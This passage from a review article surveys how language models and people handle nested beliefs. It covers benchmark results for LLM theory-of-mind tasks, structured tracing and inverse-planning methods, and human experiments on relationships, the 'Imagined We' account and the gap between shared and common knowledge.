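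The researchers then blocked each model from using one paragraph of a story at a time and measured how much less likely its original answer became. When the answer was right, hiding the paragraph describing the event that settled the full chain cut the answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000 on average, while hiding a paragraph that settled a shorter chain made little difference. When a model had instead given the answer to a shorter chain, hiding the event that settled that shorter chain had the largest effect in 81 per cent of cases for Gemma and 90 per cent for Qwen3, and hiding the event that should have settled the question had almost no effect.

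The models had therefore relied on the wrong event, which is a more specific error than guessing or losing track of the story. Their errors resemble those of five-year-olds who fall back on a first-order answer, and of adults who, Wilson and colleagues suspected, follow only part of the chain. But the resemblance is only in the answers, since nobody has traced people's errors to a particular part of a story in this way.

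### Writing down who saw what

If models lose track of the chain, a program can keep track for them. HOPTRACE, from the same paper, asks a language model to read the story once and convert it into a list of records. Each record contains:

- where the object is, or where someone says or thinks it is
- whose own belief changed
- who had access to this information, and who knew about whose access.

The third item has to preserve direction. If Amy and Ben together watch Carol look into the fridge, and Carol doesn't notice them, we can conclude from the record what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, but not what Carol thinks Amy thinks.

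An ordinary program then answers the questions. For the four-person chain in the cake story, it searches backwards from the latest record until it finds one that covers Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan in that order. The only such record is the one from the table. The program also searches separately for each shorter chain, which leaves a trace that a person can check.

On the full-order questions about the narratives, HOPTRACE averaged 76.6 per cent across the four models. Asking the models to reason step by step gave 55.2 per cent, and two methods that are more elaborate and also work through the perspectives gave 55.3 and 54.9. The gap was widest at fifth order, where HOPTRACE scored 81.0 per cent and the best alternative 42.5. HOPTRACE also helped models that used extended thinking, raising their fourth-order average from 60.5 to 83.2 per cent.

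Reducing the method's records to a plain list of who was involved lowered accuracy by 23.5 points. When language models were given the search rules to apply in place of the program, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as before, but accuracy fell to 29.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 34.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

In a smaller test, the program answered all 90 questions correctly when given correct records written by hand. This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used the same rules as the program to decide which answers were right. This shared design may also partly explain HOPTRACE's lead on HOPTOM. HOPTRACE still came first on Hi-ToM, which other researchers wrote, scoring 84.9 per cent compared with 73.3 per cent for step-by-step reasoning.

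### Recursive models of why people act

HOPTRACE works out beliefs from who saw what, but it cannot infer a belief or a goal from someone's choices. Two other systems make such inferences through inverse planning, with probabilities from language models.

*MuMA-ToM* includes 900 questions, based on videos and text, about two people in a simulated home. In one, David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah then moves it to the coffee table. If she is trying to help him, she must think he wanted it on the coffee table, but if she is trying to hinder him, she may know he wanted it on the desk. To answer such questions, the observer must infer one person's belief about another's goal, which requires second-order theory of mind.

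*MuMA-ToM* proposes a system called LIMP, which starts from several combinations of what Sarah believes, whether she wants to help, and what she thinks David wants. A language model estimates how likely each of her actions and remarks would be under each combination, and Bayes' rule combines the estimates. LIMP answered 76.6 per cent of all questions correctly, while the best model answering alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4 per cent and people scored 93.5 per cent. The researchers explain that language models are better at producing a lie for someone with a given motive than at recognising that motive from a lie. But LIMP stops at two levels and never explicitly estimates what one person believes about another's beliefs. It gives the language model a record of everything both people have done and relies on the model to take those beliefs into account.

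Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, went further by having the program decide which mental states to include. It begins with as few as possible and adds more if the answer is too uncertain. The score for each version is

−(uncertainty about the answer) − 0.02 × (number of unobserved variables)

The program measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0.693 for an even choice between two answers. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and then a monkey damages them. The program first uses what Kavya might have noticed and gives an even chance that she still believes the roses are fresh, for a score of −0.733. When it also uses her goal and the fact that she starts arranging the roses in a bouquet, the probability rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195. This score is above the threshold of −0.693, so the program answers.

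For nested beliefs, the program draws one possible state of the world from the outer person's beliefs, treats it as the world the next person inhabits, and repeats this until it reaches the innermost person. The table shows how this affected GPT-4o's accuracy on Hi-ToM. SimToM is a simpler method that tells the language model to take a character's perspective.

| Hi-ToM order | GPT-4o alone | With SimToM | With AutoToM |
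|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Second | 40.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Third | 27.5% | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| Fourth | 25.0% | 57.5% | 55.0% |

Both methods more than doubled GPT-4o's fourth-order score, so such a gain does not require recursion. These questions are also a poor test of AutoToM's recursion, because few of them need four separate events and many have disputed answers. AutoToM's advantage over SimToM was much clearer on *MuMA-ToM*, where the observer has to explain why people acted as they did. Zhang and colleagues report 81.4 per cent for AutoToM and 47.6 per cent for SimToM on that benchmark.

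Other things besides depth make such questions hard for language models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was about 15 per cent lower for second-order false beliefs than for first-order ones. The models did far worse on tasks about what another person can perceive from where they are, with a median accuracy of about 20 per cent.

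### Feelings about beliefs

Beliefs about other people's beliefs also affect how people expect one another to feel. *AffToM* (Hu, Jin et al., 2026) tested this with questions about videos of social situations. In one video, a wife sees a forged medical report. Her husband realises that she now thinks he is infertile, so he expects her to feel wronged. Later he sees her find the genuine report and expects her to feel disbelief and guilt. To say how he thinks she feels, a viewer has to remember which report he has seen her read.

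The best model tested, GPT-5.5, answered 52.1 per cent of these multi-person questions correctly, or 57.0 per cent with subtitles. People scored 84.6 per cent on a sample of the questions. When the researchers asked about the same people before and after a revelation, models did better on the later question. On the earlier one, they often used information that only came out afterwards. Models' errors on HOPTOM have a similar source, because its shorter chains depend on later events. In both tests, models answer with something that one of the people in the chain does not yet know, or that the others don't realise he knows.

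This may be partly due to training. Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, partly by rewarding it for reasoning from the right person's viewpoint. Its accuracy on the multi-person questions rose from 37.2 to 50.6 per cent, and its score on Hi-ToM, which has no videos or emotions, rose from 43.8 to 50.3.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

All these tests measure inferences about what somebody thinks, but a communicator also has to decide how to act on those inferences. The study of signalling routes recorded GPT-4's choices but did not compare them with its predictions of what the observer would conclude at each step, so the model's failures could have come from either the inference or the decision.

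In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both stages on the same tasks. Two or more agents, each run by a language model, share a simulated house. Each can enter different rooms and knows different things, and they may send only a few messages. One might have to put an object on a particular table that only another agent can identify. The agents succeed if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that the agents could complete it when they all had full information.

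They tested seven models: Gemini-Pro, Gemini-Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, o3, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2. On the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but the models answered an average of 45.0 per cent of the questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the first result counts only tasks completed in every attempt, while the second is an average. On average, the models completed about 5 per cent of the hard tasks.

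That is still a large difference, but models do not always answer better than they act. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5 per cent and Gemini-Pro 39.2 per cent, but each answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 per cent on both measures. The program that created the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that earlier models had failed to complete, so the researchers were selecting for failures of action. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro's score on the questions rose from 27.5 to 63.3 per cent, while its completion rate fell from 39.2 to 6.7 per cent. Scores on the questions were therefore a poor guide to how well a model would act, and could overstate or understate it.

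Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object on the wrong one. In another, the only agent that knew the right table tried to message a partner it could not reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could. In a third, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner was not allowed to enter.

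Few of these mistakes involve deep nesting. An agent needs only first-order theory of mind to see that its partner doesn't know which cabinet to use, but it has to notice this in time to send a message. GPT-5 did much better at the belief-planting task in Slater and colleagues' study, where it could predict exactly what each character would see and do. In the house, the agents' partners make their own plans, and nobody prompts the agents to ask what those partners know.

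## Relationships and shared viewpoints as alternatives to deeper recursion

Old friends who cook together rarely have to work out what the other knows, because they know each other's habits and can both see the kitchen. Some researchers build this kind of shared knowledge into their models instead of adding another order of reasoning.

### Two people as a single planner

Suppose Alice and Bob buy a burrito from a food truck and take turns biting into it. An ordinary inverse-planning model would infer that they both wanted the burrito. Most onlookers would also infer that they are a couple or close friends. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that makes both inferences.

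A recursive model might have Alice consider whether Bob would mind sharing, and what he would think of her for suggesting it. Chen and colleagues instead treat the pair as one actor, a "we-agent", that chooses for both of them. They assume that people in a stable relationship already know what they are both comfortable with and don't need to negotiate. The value of a joint action *a* is

U(a) = w₁ × desire × satisfaction(a) − w₂ × effort(a) − w₃ × risk(a) × (1 − intimacy)^γ

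Satisfaction is how fully the action gives the pair what they want, and effort is the total work for both. Risk is how far the action exposes them to each other, for instance through saliva or secrets. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort of a risky action. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term matters. Earlier models already included desire and effort, but the last term, discomfort, is new.

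The we-agent chooses an action by softmax, and the observer applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the burrito is worth 2 to the pair and leaving without it is worth 0. Cutting the burrito in half lowers its value by 0.6 if there is a knife nearby and by 3 if the nearest one is at another truck. Biting from the same burrito lowers its value by 3 in a formal relationship and by nothing in an intimate one. The table shows what an observer who began undecided would conclude after seeing them share bites.

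| Situation | Chance of sharing bites if formal | If intimate | Observer's belief that they are intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife nearby | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Knife far away | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Knife far away, burrito worth 4 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Sharing bites is weaker evidence of intimacy when hunger or a distant knife could also explain it.

The observer's inference is first-order. The model treats intimacy as a feature of the pair's surroundings, like a wall that makes one route harder, and does not represent what either person thinks about the other.

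The inference also depends on what else the pair could have done. Chen and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, propose alternative actions for each story and rate each action for satisfaction, effort and risk. This let them test the model on everyday situations instead of grids with a fixed set of moves.

### Six experiments on everyday stories

The researchers tested the model on 1,554 US adults. Each participant read 16 short stories in which a pair went without something, made an effort to share it at a distance, or shared it more intimately. Before and after learning what the pair did, participants rated whatever the story left out: how much the pair wanted the thing, how close they were, or how much effort the more distant option would take.

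The researchers compared the full model with two simpler ones. One omitted discomfort, as earlier inverse planning models did, and the other included only discomfort. The last two columns of the table show the full model's gain over each simpler model, in log-likelihood per participant, when predicting answers to stories not used for fitting. A gain of 0.08 means that a participant's answers are about 1.08 times as likely under the full model as under the simpler one, and a gain of 4.48 means they are about 88 times as likely.

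| Experiment | People | What they inferred | Correlation with full model | Gain over no discomfort | Gain over discomfort only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, food | 481 | Desire | 0.992 | 0.08 | 3.30 |
| 1b, food | 237 | Desire and effort | 0.993 | 0.34 | 5.74 |
| 2a, food | 239 | Relationship | 0.992 | 4.48 | 0.08 |
| 2b, food | 120 | Relationship and effort | 0.988 | 2.57 | 3.11 |
| 3a, other | 239 | Desire and effort | 0.990 | 0.15 | 4.30 |
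| 3b, other | 238 | Relationship and effort | 0.982 | 2.21 | 1.77 |

The largest gains are unsurprising, because a model cannot infer relationships or desires that it does not represent. The patterns in participants' answers are more informative. Participants took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and declining to share as stronger evidence of indifference when the relationship was close. If two people in a formal relationship bit from the same burrito, participants tended to infer that a knife was hard to get. Neither simpler model reproduced all of these patterns.

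Experiments 3a and 3b replaced food with things like earbuds, a sleeping bag, salary details and an unlocked phone. The model's predictions for the new stories correlated with people's answers at 0.977, even though its weights were fitted only to the food stories.

The correlations are so high partly because they compare averages. Differences between stories and conditions accounted for only 24 to 50 per cent of the variation in individual answers, depending on the experiment and the question. Chen and colleagues also departed from their published plan. They made correlation the primary measure instead of log-likelihood, and after examining the model's errors they gave extra weight to some of the alternative actions. Under the original plan, the full model did better than the one without discomfort in four of the six experiments, but not in 1b or 3a.

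These results don't show that relationships can replace recursion, because neither competing model was recursive. A recursive model could include the same discomfort term in Alice's prediction of whether Bob would mind. Participants also rated the pair's desire as a whole, so their ratings could reveal little about any difference between what Alice wanted and what Bob wanted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that modeling the pair as a single planner leaves out how two people come to share expectations, as well as cases where one takes part reluctantly or without consent.

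### One imagined mind

Tao Gao and colleagues apply a similar idea to the people who are acting. In their "Imagined We" approach, each partner imagines a single mind that directs them all, infers what it intends, and does their own part. No such mind exists, and partners may imagine it differently at first, so each keeps revising their version based on what the others do. They don't need endlessly nested beliefs about each other, because each reasons about what "we" intend. In psychology, Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues similarly propose in *Theory of collective mind* that people represent a shared perspective in which their own experience and other people's converge.

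*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* tested this in a game where several hunters had to corner one of several moving prey. In one example with four prey, an Imagined We hunter first inferred a different target than its two partners did, but all three settled on one prey and caught it. Teams of people and teams of Imagined We hunters performed well however many prey there were, and mixed teams did about as well as people alone. Agents that had learned only to share rewards often chased different prey. The comparison shows that sharing a reward is not enough to make partners commit to one target, but it leaves open how hunters with nested beliefs would do.

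*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to communication and did compare it with recursion. In its example, someone at a table exclaims "the glass!" and the other person moves a glass back from the edge. The exclamation leaves unclear which glass the speaker means and what to do with it. The listener can work this out by considering what would be useful to both of them and who is better placed to do it. If the speaker could easily have reached a glass herself, she probably means another one.

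The imagined mind contains only common ground, the information that partners publicly share. A signal updates it in two steps:

- P(goal | signal) ∝ P(signal | goal) × P(goal)
- P(action | signal) = Σ P(action | goal) × P(goal | signal), summed over the possible goals.

The speaker knows the true goal, so she predicts these actions and chooses a signal according to how much they would benefit the pair.

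Stacy and colleagues simulated two agents on a grid of coloured shapes. Only the sender knew which shape was the target. The sender could walk to it or name one feature, such as "green", and leave the walking to the receiver. Both earned 8 points if either reached the target and lost 1 for each step. The comparison model was an adapted Rational Speech Act model whose sender also weighed walking against speaking.

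With nine shapes on the grid, the Imagined We pair earned 71.5 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 3.7 per cent for the rival pair. The researchers then varied the depth of recursion on grids with six shapes and a barrier in one of two positions. The shallowest Imagined We pair earned 77.7 and 64.0 per cent for the two barrier positions, while the deepest Rational Speech Act pair earned 50.0 and 44.5 per cent.

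The rival model was at a disadvantage, however, because its receiver interpreted the word without considering why the sender hadn't gone herself. A fuller recursive receiver would also draw inferences from that choice and could rule out shapes close to the sender. So the simulations show that considering who should act is useful, but not that a receiver needs a shared viewpoint to do it. The Imagined We agents also gained from recursion, by about 19 and 25 per cent with the two barriers. They did worst when a deeper sender met the shallowest receiver, much like the mismatched pairs in the Tacit Communication Game.

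### What pointing at a broken stick can mean

*Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy et al., 2021), from the same group, gives a recursive account of pointing. In its example, a young hunter notices a broken stick and thinks nothing of it. When an experienced hunter points at it, he realises that their prey has passed that way. He had already seen the stick, so the new information comes from her decision to point.

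In the model, the guide predicts what the hunter will do from his beliefs but judges the outcome by her own. Jiang and colleagues call this Smithian helping, after Adam Smith's account of empathy. It resembles what children do when another child asks for chocolate that would make her sick and they give her fruit snacks instead. The guide's choice follows

P(point) ∝ exp(α × (value of his belief after pointing − value before))

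where both values are her estimates of how well he will do.

Suppose Ana is guiding Ben, and a deer has gone left or right at a fork. There is a stick on the left path. Ben thinks the probability that the deer went left is 0.4, so he is about to go right, and Ana knows this. She also expects him to go left if she points at the stick. Pointing would therefore make the hunt succeed if the deer went left and fail if it went right, while not pointing would have the opposite result. With a catch worth 1, no catch worth 0 and α = 2, she points 88 per cent of the time if the deer went left and 12 per cent if it went right. When Ben sees her point, he uses Bayes' rule to raise his probability for left to 0.83. This takes second-order inference, because he considers what she thinks he believes.

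In Stacy and colleagues' method, Ana's gesture makes the stick common ground, and Ben asks which joint plan the gesture fits. If pointing at the stick fits "we go left" four times as well as "we go right", his belief in left rises from 0.4 to 0.73. He doesn't need to consider what she thought he was about to do.

The accounts differ more if Ben already leans towards the left path and both of them know it.

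| Ben's belief in left before Ana points | After second-order inference | After shared-viewpoint inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, about to go right | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 0.6, about to go left | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Under second-order inference, Ana's pointing in the second case gives Ben no information, because he would have gone left anyway and she had no more reason to point if the deer was there than if it wasn't. Under the shared-viewpoint account, her pointing makes him more confident that the deer is there. This contrast applies to the simplest Imagined We receiver. A receiver who also considered why Ana chose this signal would notice that it was unnecessary.

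Jiang and colleagues simulated their account with a hunter who has one arrow and must infer from smells which of three tiles hides a monster. A guide knows where the monster is but can only point at a smell the hunter has already noticed. Hunters who interpreted the pointing did better than those who ignored it and those who just counted the smell twice. The researchers say this advantage disappeared when the penalty for moving was very small or very large, because the guide could not help. That fits the theory, but in the overall test the advantage did not depend significantly on the penalty (p = 0.41).

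### Shared knowledge that falls short of common knowledge

The shared-viewpoint account assumes that partners can tell what is in their common ground. Philosophers and game theorists often describe common ground as common knowledge, the endless series of knowing that the other knows, which Schiffer called mutual knowledge. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) used "shared knowledge" for a series that stops after a finite number of steps, and tested whether people act as though shared and common knowledge were different.

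In their game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting in the canteen. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. The worst outcomes are going to different places and going to the canteen too late.

A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, because her colleague arrived at 8:30 or 8:50. But if he arrived at 8:50, he doesn't know that she is in time. If she arrives at 8:30, she can be sure he knows that both are in time, though he may not know that she knows this. Each earlier arrival time adds another level of knowledge about what the other knows, but none produces common knowledge.

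A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrived at 9:00 and went to the office. If that makes 8:50 unsafe, a player who arrives at 8:40 has to worry about a colleague who arrived at 8:50, and the same argument works back to the earliest bus. The players can be sure of avoiding a mismatch only if both always go to the office.

In the main experiment, 680 online players each started with a 10-dollar bonus and played up to ten rounds. They also said how certain they were that their partner would make the same choice. A mismatch cost a player 9.21 dollars if they were very certain and 1.39 dollars if they were very uncertain. Two players who always went to the office and were very certain would have kept 9.80 dollars each, but players kept an average of 2.36 dollars.

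Another 122 students played for up to 30 rounds and were not paid for their scores. Across all the experiments, people went to the canteen about half the time at 8:50 and about 90 per cent of the time at 8:40. Repeated losses hardly changed this. When the researchers asked which arrival time the players could have agreed on as safe, about three quarters chose a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 per cent correctly said there was none. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it would be common knowledge that both players were in time, though some may have been using the phrase in its everyday sense.

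Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few layers of shared knowledge for common knowledge. The players' answers to the question about a safe time are stronger evidence of this than their choices alone. Most people who arrived early went to the canteen, so a player who understood the whole argument and went to her office at 8:20 would usually have ended up there alone. Always going to the office is safe only if the other player does the same, and the players could not agree on this in advance. But the question asked them to imagine such an agreement, and nearly all of them still got it wrong.

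This suggests that people do form something like a shared viewpoint, but too readily. An Imagined We partner should include only public information in that viewpoint, which would exclude the fact that both players are in time whichever bus they took. People seem to include it once they know it to a depth of one or two. This may do little harm in everyday life, since colleagues can phone each other, and Bolander and colleagues suggest that the illusion might even encourage cooperation.

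### Where each mind needs its own model

A shared viewpoint works best when partners want the same thing and have similar information. The case for recursion depends on situations where their goals or information differ.

Deception is the clearest case in which a shared viewpoint does not replace recursion. A sender who reports more red marbles than she drew has to keep what she knows apart from what she wants the receiver to believe, and the receiver has to consider that she may be doing this. The Imagined We assumes that a signal serves both partners, and a liar exploits that assumption.

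A shared viewpoint also cannot represent someone's mistaken belief about oneself. Suppose Ben wrongly thinks Ana wants an apple, and she has overheard him say so. An Imagined We speaker can distinguish her own goal from common ground, so Ana can tell Ben something he doesn't know. But his mistake is not public, so the imagined mind does not include it. To correct him tactfully or take advantage of his mistake, Ana needs to represent what he thinks she wants. Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner represents a belief of this kind when it notices that a teacher overestimates what it knows.

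First encounters are a less clear case because strangers have no history together, though they may share a culture and a view of the same room. Chen and colleagues use Herbert Clark's distinction between communal common ground, which members of a community share, and personal common ground, which belongs to a particular pair. Their participants could use communal common ground to judge formal relationships, including those between new acquaintances, but the model does not explain how two strangers build personal common ground. Stacy and colleagues' agents also had no history, but they saw the same grid and knew the same rules.

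Stacy and colleagues' simulations directly compared a shared-viewpoint model with a recursive one, but all the simulated agents were honest and cooperative. Neither Stacy and colleagues, nor Chen and colleagues, nor the hunting study compared the two approaches on deception, mistaken beliefs about oneself or first encounters between people.

The fork in the path could be used in an experiment with people. Suppose Ana secretly learns that Ben is going to take the left path, where the deer went. If she reasons about his mind, she has no need to point at the stick. If she reasons only from what they publicly share, she should point as often as before.
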